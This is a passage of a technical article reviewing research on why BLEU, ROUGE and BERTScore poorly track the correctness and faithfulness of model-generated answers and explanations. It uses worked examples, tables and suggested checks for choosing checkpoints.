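An answer shares common words with a reference even when the two are about different things. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this adds to scores, using 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. It scored five models' answers against people's replies to the same question, and then against replies to a different question. The models' average ROUGE-L scores were between 16.7 and 21.8 out of 100 for the correct pairs, while the mismatched pairs averaged 12.3. So an answer to the wrong question would, on average, get more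 than half of any model's ROUGE-L score. Raw BERTScore was only one to three points higher for the correct pairs.

Whether an explanation is right can depend on only a few of its words. If it depends on five words out of 200, getting all five wrong lowers single-word precision by at most 2.5 percentage points. A checkpoint can make up that loss by using a few more phrases typical of the references.

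### Answers of a sentence or less

The problem appears even in short answers. In an example from *KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021), the reference says that a hypothesis test has four steps, and the model writes "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test." Seven of the answer's nine words match the reference. The answer scores 0.78 on single-word BLEU and 0.71 on ROUGE-L, but human raters gave it 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

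Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict which words of an answer matter for the question, and used its predictions as weights in the usual scores. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with human ratings of correctness, before and after weighting.

| Dataset | Average answer length (words) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | ROUGE-L, weighted | BERTScore, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
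| SemEval | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| AVSD | 9.4 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MS MARCO | 16.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The ordinary scores did worst on MS MARCO, which has the longest answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because SemEval has the shortest answers and still gives lower correlations than NarrativeQA. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, who collected the ratings for SemEval and NarrativeQA, attribute the difference to freer wording in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (2019). SemEval's questions concern everyday situations, and some of its answers share no words with the question or the passage. BERTScore didn't solve this problem in their tests, where its rank correlation on SemEval was 0.41, against 0.57 for ROUGE-L. Lee and colleagues got 0.60 for BERTScore from the same ratings, presumably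 with different settings.

The weighting more than doubled ROUGE-L's correlation on MS MARCO. Some of that gain came from training the weighting model on other MS MARCO questions, but the correlation was still 0.60 without them. The gain may not carry over to explanations, such as why a pipe burst, because the model was trained on questions whose answer is a short phrase in a passage, and an explanation has no such phrase.

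### A question copied five times

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on paragraph-length answers. They used ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with about 12 human answers per question. They also scored texts that don't answer the question, to see what a given score means.

| Text scored against the human answers | ROUGE-L, validation set |
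|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up documents before writing | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system of this kind | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Copies of the question scored higher than both earlier systems, and Krishna and colleagues' system scored higher than the human answer. But when people compared that system's answer with the longest human answer, they said the human one answered the question better in 68% of 203 comparisons and the system's in 14%, with the rest tied. They judged the human answer more factually correct 76% of the time and the system's 2%. Most of these volunteers were computer science graduate students who often didn't know the subject, so experts might have given different figures, but the gap is very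 large.

The human score is probably somewhat too low. Reddit users can read the existing answers before adding their own and may avoid repeating them, which reduces the overlap between human answers. This doesn't explain why a copied question scores 20.0.

Leakage between the training and validation sets can also raise scores. In ELI5, at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. Copying the longest answer to the most similar training question scored 20.7, again more than either earlier system.

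### How length changes the score

Krishna and colleagues then cut short their system's answers, which averaged 187 tokens. The first tenth of each answer, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4. The first 30%, about 56 tokens, scored 22.2, which is higher than the longest human answer's score, and the first half scored 23.4. Repeating the first tenth ten times raised its score only to 18.2, so extra text has to contain new words to raise the score much.

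The formula for ROUGE-L F1 explains why this works. With $m$ matched words, an answer of $a$ words and a reference of $b$ words, the score is $2m/(a+b)$. Suppose one more word has a probability $q$ of extending the match. On average it raises the score if

$$q > \frac{m}{a+b} = \frac{F1}{2}.$$

At a score of 0.24, adding a word raises the score on average if the word has more than a 12% chance of matching. Words like "the", "of" and "because" can have that good a chance while much of the reference is still unmatched. As the answer grows, fewer unmatched words remain, and eventually each new word lowers the score.

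Longer answers can therefore score lower when the references are short. The Reddit replies in Krishnappa and colleagues' dataset averaged 19 words. The two models whose answers averaged 12 and 15 words had ROUGE-L scores of 21.1 and 21.8, while the three that averaged 27 to 33 words scored between 16.7 and 18.1. Evaluations by three LLM judges showed only weak differences between the five models, so length probably explains most of the ROUGE-L ranking. The direction of the bias depends on how long the references are, so a developer can't assume that it always favors longer answers.

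### Comparison with expert preferences

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. For each question, an expert chose the better of two answers and explained why. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question, and 260 judgements cost $845. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times in a sample of 50 explanations, compared with 20 times in 50 explanations by crowd workers on an earlier project.

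Xu and colleagues then checked how often the answer people picked also got the higher automatic score. They added comparisons from Krishna and colleagues and from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering. The last column shows the result of always picking the longer answer.

| Comparisons | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, better answer overall | 129 | 58% | 57% | 68% |
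| WebGPT, two model answers, better overall | 1,923 | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| WebGPT, human against model, more factual | 149 | 46% | 48% | 57% |
| Krishna, human against model, better overall | 419 | 43% | 46% | 61% |
| Krishna, human against model, more factual | 151 | 40% | 39% | 68% |
| Krishna, two model answers, better overall | 370 | 52% | 61% | 48% |
| Krishna, two model answers, more factual | 169 | 51% | 61% | 57% |

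Experts agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs, so even a perfect score couldn't match every judgement. ROUGE and BERTScore were still far below that level, and choosing the longer answer did better than either. The expert figures are imprecise because Xu and colleagues could compute ROUGE and BERTScore on only 109 of the pairs; the history questions had no second human answer to use as a reference. The 95% interval for ROUGE runs from about 49% to 67%, so it might be no better than guessing. The order is the same on the much larger WebGPT set, with length ahead of both scores.

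Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore was distinguishable from chance at matching human judgments of factual accuracy in the WebGPT pairs. QAFactEval matched those judgments 69% of the time. Its advantage is that it checks an answer against the retrieved documents, while ROUGE and BERTScore only compare it with another answer.

Combining the two scores would have helped little. They ranked 63% of pairs the same way. If that rate also held on the expert pairs, both would be right on 39% of them and both wrong on 24%. When the scores agreed, they would be right 62% of the time, only about four points better than ROUGE alone. They would disagree on more than a third of the pairs, leaving those undecided.

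The models in this study date from 2021 and 2022. The closest recent repetition is *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), in which people rated the correctness and informativeness of 2,079 answers from seven newer models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, though the raters weren't specialists in the seven fields. The results depended heavily on the kind of question. On factual questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, slightly higher than a GPT-4 judge's. On ambiguous factual questions, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.16, respectively. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, they were −0.08 and −0.24, so a higher BERTScore tended to go with a worse rating.

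Evaluation organizers still use ROUGE and BERTScore for technical answers. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a test of scientific question answering in which these two scores are the main measures of answer quality.

### A reference's style favors models trained on it

In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to answer questions about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. Llama 3.3 70B generated both the training and the test question-answer pairs from medical literature, using the same procedure. Fine-tuning therefore taught the models the style of the reference answers as well as the medical content.

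The next table compares the tuned 8-billion-parameter model with three models that had no such training. One is the original 8B model with retrieval, meaning it receives relevant passages along with the question. The ranks are out of seven models and allow ties.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | Rank, LLM judge | Median rank, cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned 8B | 0.120 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 5 | 5.5 |
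| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.069 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Original 8B | 0.079 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Original 8B with retrieval | 0.076 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 5 | 1 |

The tuned model had by far the highest BLEU of the four. But a cardiologist ranked Claude first, tied with the 8B model with retrieval, and the LLM judge also ranked Claude first. On 40 complex questions that the cardiologist wrote, the tuned models gave more completely wrong answers than the same models before tuning.

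Precision and recall help explain the result. Claude's answers contained more of the reference's words than the tuned model's did, but also more words that weren't in the reference. Those extra words could have been padding or correct details that the reference left out, and BLEU and ROUGE precision count both the same way.

Fine-tuning did improve the 8B model. The judge marked about 50 more of 417 answers correct after tuning, and accuracy on a large set of multiple-choice questions rose from 81.6% to 87.5%. The cardiologist's harder questions also differed in format from the training data, so they tested something the validation references didn't cover. The tuned model's BLEU gain over the original therefore reflected some learning, but its higher BLEU score than Claude's didn't show that it knew more than Claude.

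### Does this matter within one run?

A developer choosing a checkpoint compares versions of one model from the same training run, rather than a tuned Llama with Claude. The checkpoints share their training data, and after the first few hundred steps they may all have learned the format of the references. Their answers could then vary much less in length and style than answers from different laboratories' systems, and the scores could reflect more of the content. None of these studies compared the scores of checkpoints from one run with human ratings of correctness, but several made similar comparisons.

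The last two rows of the table of human preferences are the most useful. Both answers in each pair came from the same trained model, and Krishna and colleagues changed only the documents it received or how randomly it chose words. ROUGE was no better than chance at picking the preferred or more factual answer. BERTScore picked it 61% of the time in both cases, which is probably a real signal, though a weak one.

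Changing the amount of randomness also shows how one score can hide a trade-off. The less random setting had the higher ROUGE-L (24.4 against 22.6), and people more often said its answers addressed the question better (41% to 30%). But they more often found the other setting's answers more coherent (50% to 27%) and more factual (37% to 30%), though the difference in factuality could easily be noise.

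Xian and colleagues' results partly support the reply. On the Yahoo! questions, BERTScore's correlation of −0.24 appears to come from pooling all seven models' answers. The correlations average about 0.02 when computed separately for each model. Much of the negative relationship therefore came from differences between models, which would matter less within a run, but removing those differences left almost no relationship. On the Wikipedia questions, the correlation was about 0.56 either way.

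Ahrens and colleagues also tested several versions of each tuned model that differed only in their fine-tuning settings. Of three 70B versions, the one with the highest BLEU (0.136, against 0.129 and 0.128) had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (88.4%, against 92.0% and 92.1%). It also had the lowest ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Among the 8B versions, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were lowest for one whose accuracy had dropped to 79.2%, although its BLEU was higher than that of the most accurate version. This suggests that ROUGE-L and BERTScore may help spot a damaged model, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether a model writes correct explanations.

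Even a 61% success rate leaves little margin for bias. Suppose checkpoint B gives the better answer on 55% of questions and checkpoint A on 45%. A score that picks the better answer 61% of the time would favor B on

$$0.55 \times 0.61 + 0.45 \times 0.39 = 0.511$$

of them. A developer who counted wins would need about 8,000 questions to distinguish 51.1% from an even split. If a difference in length tipped just 2% of the questions from B to A, A would come out ahead, and more questions would only make the wrong result look more certain.

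### Logging length at every checkpoint

Developers can easily check whether answer length varies across checkpoints in their own run. For each checkpoint, they can record the average and median answer length, the share of answers that reach the maximum length, and ROUGE precision and recall separately. They can include the references' lengths in the same table for comparison. If the combined score rises while the answers move closer to the references' length, some of the gain may come from length alone.

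To check what a score gain reflects, a developer can use mismatched pairs like those of Krishnappa and colleagues, shuffling each checkpoint's answers among the questions and scoring them again. Shuffling keeps the length and general style of the answers but breaks the link to the question. Suppose ROUGE-L rises from 0.24 to 0.26 between two checkpoints, and the shuffled score rises from 0.17 to 0.19. Mismatched answers gain just as much, so the increase isn't evidence of better explanations. If the shuffled score stays at 0.17, the gain depends on matching answers to the right questions, although the answers could still be wrong.

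Developers can also adjust for length directly. Krishnappa and colleagues found that BERTScore precision separated two of their models by 0.63 standard deviations, but after they removed the part of the score that length could predict, the largest gap between any two models was 0.09. A simpler method for two checkpoints is to repeat the comparison on only the questions where their answers differ in length by less than 10%. If the lead disappears, the developer should read answers from both checkpoints before choosing the one with the higher score.

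## Why a wrong explanation can score well

An explanation can have the right length and topic and still be wrong. Suppose a question asks whether a 2,000-watt heater will blow a 13-amp fuse on a 230-volt supply. The reference answer is "No. The heater draws about 8.7 amps, which is less than the 13 amps the fuse allows." A developer can ask four different questions about the explanation a checkpoint gives:

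- Does it resemble the reference?
- Is it true?
- Does it support the answer, so that someone who accepts the explanation has a reason to accept the answer?
- Is it faithful to the model, meaning that it reports what in fact led the model to its answer?

Truth and support together make up correctness. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure only resemblance, and here is what ROUGE-1 does with three other explanations.

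| Explanation | True? | Supports the answer? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. The heater draws about 3.7 amps, which is less than the 13 amps the fuse allows." | No | It would if it were true | 0.94 |
| "No. The heater draws about 8.7 amps, which is more than the fridge and the television draw." | Yes | No | 0.71 |
| "No. At 230 volts it takes under nine amps, and the fuse can carry thirteen." | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

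The only correct explanation has by far the lowest score.

The table has no column for faithfulness because it can't be judged from the text alone. Suppose a checkpoint answers "no" to every question about fuses and then writes the reference word for word. Its explanation is true, supports the answer and scores 1.00, but no calculation led to the answer. The explanation with 3.7 amps, however, could be faithful if the model reached that figure and relied on it.

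Real datasets contain similar cases. *e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) contains people's explanations for natural language inference, a task in which each pair of sentences is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Whether an explanation supports an answer therefore depends on the answer, but a similarity score compares only the generated and reference explanations.

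Camburu and colleagues also tested one of their models on another dataset, SICK-E. When the model chose the right label, only 31% of its explanations were correct. The wrong ones were still generally valid statements on the right topic, so many were presumably true but didn't support the label.

### Small edits that change the meaning

Changing a single word or number can make a technical explanation wrong. The reference in this example has 17 words: "The bearing overheated because the pump failed, and oil below 2 bar does not reach the shaft." The next table gives scores for four edited copies of it and one correct paraphrase, "Without a working pump there was too little oil pressure to lubricate the shaft, so its bearing ran hot." The scores come from the same hand calculations as in the salt example, with exponential smoothing for BLEU.

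| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" deleted | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| "2 bar" changed to "20 bar" | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| "bearing" and "shaft" swapped | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cause and effect reversed ("The pump failed because the bearing overheated") | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

BLEU usually falls the most, but its lowest score for an edited copy is still more than ten times its score for the paraphrase.

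A false step in a chain of reasoning can also undermine every step after it. Suppose an explanation has ten steps of 20 words each, and a wrong step differs from the reference by one word. Checkpoint A gets each step right 95% of the time and checkpoint B 90% of the time. If errors in different steps are independent, A gets the entire explanation right $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time and B $0.90^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. On average, 99.75% of A's words and 99.5% of B's match the reference. A difference of 25 percentage points in correct explanations therefore produces a difference of only 0.25 percentage points in word overlap, which ordinary variation in wording would easily hide.

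### Tests with planted errors

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews evidence that embedding scores often miss negation, though in principle they could detect it. In one experiment, BERT, an encoder of the kind BERTScore uses, had to complete sentences like "A trout is a ___" with a category. When "not" was added, it still predicted the category that fitted the original sentence. In another, BERTScore and similar metrics rated sentences and their negations as highly similar, though that test had only 20 pairs of sentences. Larger tests found the same for most of the metrics they covered.

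Anschütz and colleagues then trained two metrics to recognize negation, using about 69,000 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased. NegBLEURT is based on a small version of BLEURT, a metric that learns to predict human quality ratings. NegMPNet compares whole sentences by the cosine between their embeddings. The researchers tested both metrics on DEMETR, a collection of translations with planted errors. In the figures below, higher numbers mean a metric was more sensitive to an error.

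| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet, before training | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Everything in lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

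BLEURT-20, a standard version without the extra training, was less sensitive to a wrong number than to a spelling mistake or missing capitals. The two MPNet columns show the same model before and after training. Training made it more than four times as sensitive to negation, but it remained barely sensitive to wrong numbers and became less sensitive to replaced names. So training a metric on one kind of error may do little for the others. BERTScore isn't in this table, and its figures could differ, but it uses a similar kind of encoder.

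He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, got more favorable results with a different design. They damaged human-written summaries and translations, for example by negating sentences, replacing them with irrelevant ones or cutting off the end, and checked whether each score fell. Most metrics passed most of the tests, and they don't list negation among BERTScore's weaknesses.

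The result from He and colleagues is compatible with the experiment by Chen and Eger, in which BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than chance, because the two tests make different comparisons. He and colleagues compare a damaged text with its undamaged original. ROUGE-1 would pass that test on the heater explanation, because changing the number to 3.7 amps lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.94. Chen and Eger compared a damaged near-copy with a correct paraphrase. In that comparison, ROUGE-1 gives the wrong heater explanation 0.94 and the correct paraphrase 0.25. Checkpoint selection is closer to Chen and Eger's test, since different checkpoints rarely write the same sentence with one word changed.

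When He and colleagues cut more and more off the end of news summaries, BERTScore F1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L could stay level or rise. BERTScore's recall fell, but its precision rose enough to cancel the loss. The researchers suspect that different people's summaries of an article agree more at the beginning than at the end, so a shortened summary keeps the part that matches best. An explanation that starts with common background and ends with its conclusion could likewise score as well without the conclusion. On translations of single sentences, where the human versions differed by only a few words, every metric's score fell when text was missing. The researchers recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight.

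### When the reference itself is wrong

All these tests rely on the reference being correct. *WT5?!* (Narang, Raffel and colleagues, 2020) reports many nonsensical references in CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer", but the reference explanation is "health complications". A checkpoint that explained the answer correctly would get no credit for it.

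CoS-E is an extreme case, but better datasets also contain poor references. Kayser and colleagues had people rate the human explanations in the three *e-ViL* datasets. When asked whether the explanation justified the answer, the raters chose "no" or "weak no" 9% of the time for VQA-X, 12% for VCR and 17% for e-SNLI-VE.

A model's explanations can also become better than its references. On e-SNLI, explanations from Narang and colleagues' largest model got a correctness rating 12% higher than the human explanations.

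### How the scores compare with people's ratings

Researchers still use similarity as a stand-in for human judgement. For example, *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) reports SacreBLEU and BERTScore against human-written explanations, citing earlier work that treats such similarity as a sign of how plausible users would find an explanation.

e-ViL tested this assumption on 3,566 explanations generated by four models. Each rater first answered the question about the image, and a rating counted only if that answer was correct. The rater then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes". Three people rated each explanation. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the average ratings and the automatic scores.

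| Score | All explanations | VQA-X (questions about photographs) | e-SNLI-VE (whether a sentence fits an image) | VCR (common sense about film scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

If scores and ratings were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.431 would mean that BERTScore puts about 65% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the raters. A correlation of 0.138 would mean about 55%, and BLEU-4's 0.038 would mean about 51%. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the scores do worst on VCR because its explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to give a good one. Noise in the ratings, which no score could predict, also causes some of the disagreement.

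The correlation over all explanations slightly overstates how useful a metric is to a developer with a single validation set. For BERTScore, it is 0.293 over all explanations, but the average of the correlations within each of the three datasets is 0.253. VQA-X tends to have both higher ratings and higher BERTScores than VCR, so combining the datasets adds some correlation that doesn't reflect how well BERTScore separates good explanations from bad ones on the same task.

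The study also excluded explanations of wrong answers. The weakest model answered 39% of the VCR questions correctly, so 61% of its explanations were left out. Including them could have raised the correlations if explanations of wrong answers tend to use different words from the reference, or lowered them if they tend to describe the same scene in much the same words.

Even when the answer was right, the raters marked about one in five explanations on every dataset as untrue to the image. They also marked 15% of these explanations on VQA-X and 31% on VCR as not justifying the answer well enough.

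### A model that matches people on BLEU

Each test example in e-SNLI has three human explanations. When Camburu and colleagues scored the third against the first two, its BLEU was 22.51 out of 100. Their first model scored 22.40 against the same two references, nearly the same as the human score. The researchers then read the model's explanations for 80 test examples with correct labels and found only 35% of them correct. A later model scored 27.58, well above the human score, but about a third of the explanations they checked were still wrong.

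Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, compared more models on the same data. They tested whether outside knowledge, for instance from a database of everyday facts or a pretrained language model, improved the models' explanations. Crowd workers rated the output of seven models and the human explanations on 100 sentence pairs, with five ratings for each. The workers judged whether the label, explanation and grammar were correct, and whether the explanation included the common sense it needed.

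The model with the highest BLEU scored 29.0 and the one with the lowest scored 18.8. Their BLEURT scores differed by 0.31. Yet the two models did not differ significantly on any of the four ratings.

That result could partly reflect noisy ratings. The human explanations came in the lower half on all four measures, which suggests that the raters were lenient, the references were poor, or both. Two comparisons showed a significant difference in explanation correctness, and in both the better model's BLEU was about seven points higher. The study shows that a model can lead by ten BLEU points without raters noticing an improvement, but it doesn't show that BLEU is useless.

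One of their examples shows how a wrong explanation can score higher than a better one. In the first sentence, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the second, a man performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. All the models correctly labeled this a contradiction. One model's explanation was "people can not be playing and angry at the same time", which is false. Another's was "Happy people are not angry people", which at least identifies a real conflict. Compared with the human explanation, the false one has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.29 and the other has 0.28.

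### Good grammar and wrong verdicts

A higher score can also reflect better writing rather than better reasoning. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) had three people rate explanations from 1 to 3 on several qualities. On commonsense questions, BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with the ratings for grammar, but much less with those for conciseness and sufficiency (whether the explanation shows why the answer follows). The disagreement was worse for BLEU, and many explanations with low BLEU scores still got good ratings. The researchers show these results in a chart and give no correlations.

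The average scores of two systems suggest that BLEU isn't a dependable guide to grammar either when comparing different systems. One system extracted phrases from a longer explanation, and the other rewrote the explanation. The extracting system had a higher BLEU-4 (3.78 against 2.78 out of 100) but lower ratings for grammar (1.95 against 2.97) and sufficiency (1.57 against 2.17). BERTScore correctly ranked the rewriting system higher, but only by 85.0 to 84.8.

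Wrong conclusions are easiest to see in fact-checking, where the explanation usually contains a verdict. In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of a model that received web search results in different ways. All five had ROUGE-1 scores between 25.0 and 25.6, but for the same claim, one version could begin its explanation with "True" and another with "False".

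A model that read full articles made a subtler mistake. The claim was that only 138,000 immigrants spoke no English at the last census. The reference begins "Not quite correct" and explains that 138,000 was the figure for the whole UK, including 118,000 people born abroad. The model wrote, "Correct. 118,000 people born outside the UK spoke no English or Welsh." The answer's verdict is wrong, and its figure contradicts the claim. But 10 of its 12 words appear in the reference, so its ROUGE-1, calculated by hand, is 0.47, well above the model's average of 0.35.

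Errors like these were still common in explanations from better models, whose average ROUGE-1 was between 42 and 48. Crowd workers compared the explanations with their source articles, and about 15% of the explanations contradicted the article. This figure is approximate because the raters often disagreed and the researchers used ChatGPT to break ties.

BERTScore seems better than BLEU and ROUGE for scoring explanations. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, collected ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain events affect one another). BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with the ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which generates explanations of why a text is implicitly hateful, BERTScore correlated at 0.34 with ratings of informativeness and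 0.26 with ratings of clarity, while BLEURT reached 0.50 and 0.41. But a false explanation can be clear and seem informative, so these correlations may overstate how well the scores detect errors.

### Why combining the scores doesn't solve the problem

He et al. advise using several metrics so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses, but averaging can't correct a mistake that all the scores share. For example, ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 both failed to penalize summaries with the end missing. In the table of edits to the bearing explanation, every wrong answer has higher ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU scores than the correct paraphrase. Adding BERTScore to the average would help only if it scored the paraphrase higher by enough to outweigh the other three scores.

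The e-ViL correlations give a rough idea of what combining achieves on real explanations. Suppose two scores have correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the human ratings and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If each is standardized and they get equal weight, their average has a correlation of

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}$$

with the ratings. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but it should be close enough for the rank correlations here. Kayser and colleagues don't give $\rho$, so assume it is 0.6.

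On VQA-X, the easier task, where the scores already work fairly well, averaging ROUGE-L and BERTScore would then raise the correlation slightly, from 0.43 for BERTScore alone to 0.46. On VCR, where a developer most needs help, averaging would lower it from 0.14 to 0.11, because ROUGE-L adds mostly noise. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated and had the best possible weights, the correlation on VCR would reach only 0.15.

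### Faithfulness to the model

A correct explanation can still misrepresent how the model works. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) describes faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the model's decision-making process. It warns that explanations people trust even though they are neither accurate nor faithful could be a worst case, because they make biased or mistaken decisions look convincing.

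Comparing a checkpoint's explanation with a reference answer can't measure faithfulness, even in principle. People who write reference answers explain why the answer is right without knowing how a particular checkpoint reached it. Two checkpoints may reach the same answer in different ways, yet the developer compares both explanations with the same reference.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* tested what happens when the part of a model that writes explanations has no access to the model's reasoning. In the e-UG model, one component processes the image and chooses an answer, and a second writes the explanation. The second component normally receives the question, the answer and the first component's internal features. In one variant it received only the question and answer as text, so it had to explain the answer without any information from the image.

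| Model | BERTScore, e-SNLI-VE | METEOR, e-SNLI-VE | BERTScore, VQA-X | METEOR, VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal e-UG, retrained | 81.56 | 19.24 | 86.37 | 20.56 |
| Explanations from question and answer text only | 81.19 | 19.15 | 86.61 | 21.63 |
| Explanations from answer text only | 75.02 | 8.75 | 83.43 | 17.97 |

Removing the image features barely changed the scores on e-SNLI-VE and slightly raised them on VQA-X, but it did change the explanations. For an image that contradicts the sentence "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette", the normal model wrote that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The variant without image features invented a contradiction to fit the answer, writing that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

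Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself. One approach is to remove parts of the input and see how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its answer from the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the parts of the input that most influenced the explanation. Two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

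where $x \setminus r$ is the input without $r$. If the explanation rests on what mattered for the answer, removing $r$ should greatly reduce the model's confidence, and keeping only $r$ should barely reduce it. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are therefore good signs.

Suppose the heater model gives "no" a probability of 0.90. Its explanation depends mainly on the wattage, the voltage and the fuse rating, but when those numbers are removed from the input, the model still gives "no" a probability of 0.88. Comprehensiveness is only 0.02, so the comparison of currents in the explanation probably had little effect on the answer.

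Another check adds random noise to the input. If the answer and the explanation come from the same process, they should start to break down at similar noise levels. Failing such a test is a reason to doubt that an explanation is faithful, but passing doesn't prove that it is.

These measures are still hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* predicted that e-UG would become more faithful if its explanation component had to rely on the image component's features instead of getting the question and answer again as text. A third measure compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. With this change, scores on that measure improved for the text input on e-SNLI-VE, but didn't show the expected improvement for the images or on VQA-X. The three measures also didn't always agree.

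Faithfulness matters when an explanation is supposed to show why the model itself made a decision, such as rejecting a loan application or flagging a medical scan. If the model's job is to explain why pipes burst in winter, users mainly need the explanation to be correct, so its developer doesn't need to measure faithfulness.

### Where the scores are still useful

The planted-error tests may make the scores look worse than they are. Real mistakes often involve more than one word, and an explanation with the wrong cause will usually use different words from the reference. All the e-ViL correlations were positive. On e-SNLI, BLEU also ranked Camburu and colleagues' three models correctly, with scores of 22.4, 24.1 and 27.6 for models whose explanations were correct 35%, 50% and 64% of the time. Three models are very few, but these came from one project and used the same training data, so they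 resemble checkpoints a little more than systems from different laboratories do.

Averaging over many answers helps too. Suppose a developer scores two checkpoints on 300 questions each, and the gap in their average quality is measured in standard deviations of quality across individual explanations. If the scoring errors are independent, and a difference between checkpoints affects BERTScore in the same way as a difference between explanations, the better checkpoint gets the higher average about this often:

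| Gap in quality (standard deviations) | Correlation of 0.138, as on VCR | Correlation of 0.431, as on VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 | 95% | Over 99% |

Even a weak metric can identify a badly damaged checkpoint, but it does little to distinguish similar ones on a difficult task. For example, BERTScore and METEOR were clearly lower for the e-UG variant that was given only the answer and learned little more than a stock explanation for each label.

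The calculation is less reliable late in a training run, when scoring errors may stop being independent. By then the checkpoints have learned the references' phrasing, so more of their mistakes may be near-copies of the references, like those in the planted-error tests. Camburu and colleagues describe some of their models' wrong explanations as "frustratingly close to being correct". They gave zero to one about firefighters leaving a subway station because one of its 20 words was wrong. If one checkpoint makes more of these mistakes than another, scoring more answers won't reveal it, because each mistake barely changes the score.

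## Selection criteria that test correctness directly

Similarity scores change little when an answer gets a number wrong or reverses a cause, so a developer who cares about correctness has to test for it. One of the two wrong heater explanations gave the current as 3.7 amps instead of 8.7. The other gave the right current but compared it with the fridge's current instead of the fuse's limit. The methods below differ in which of these errors they detect.

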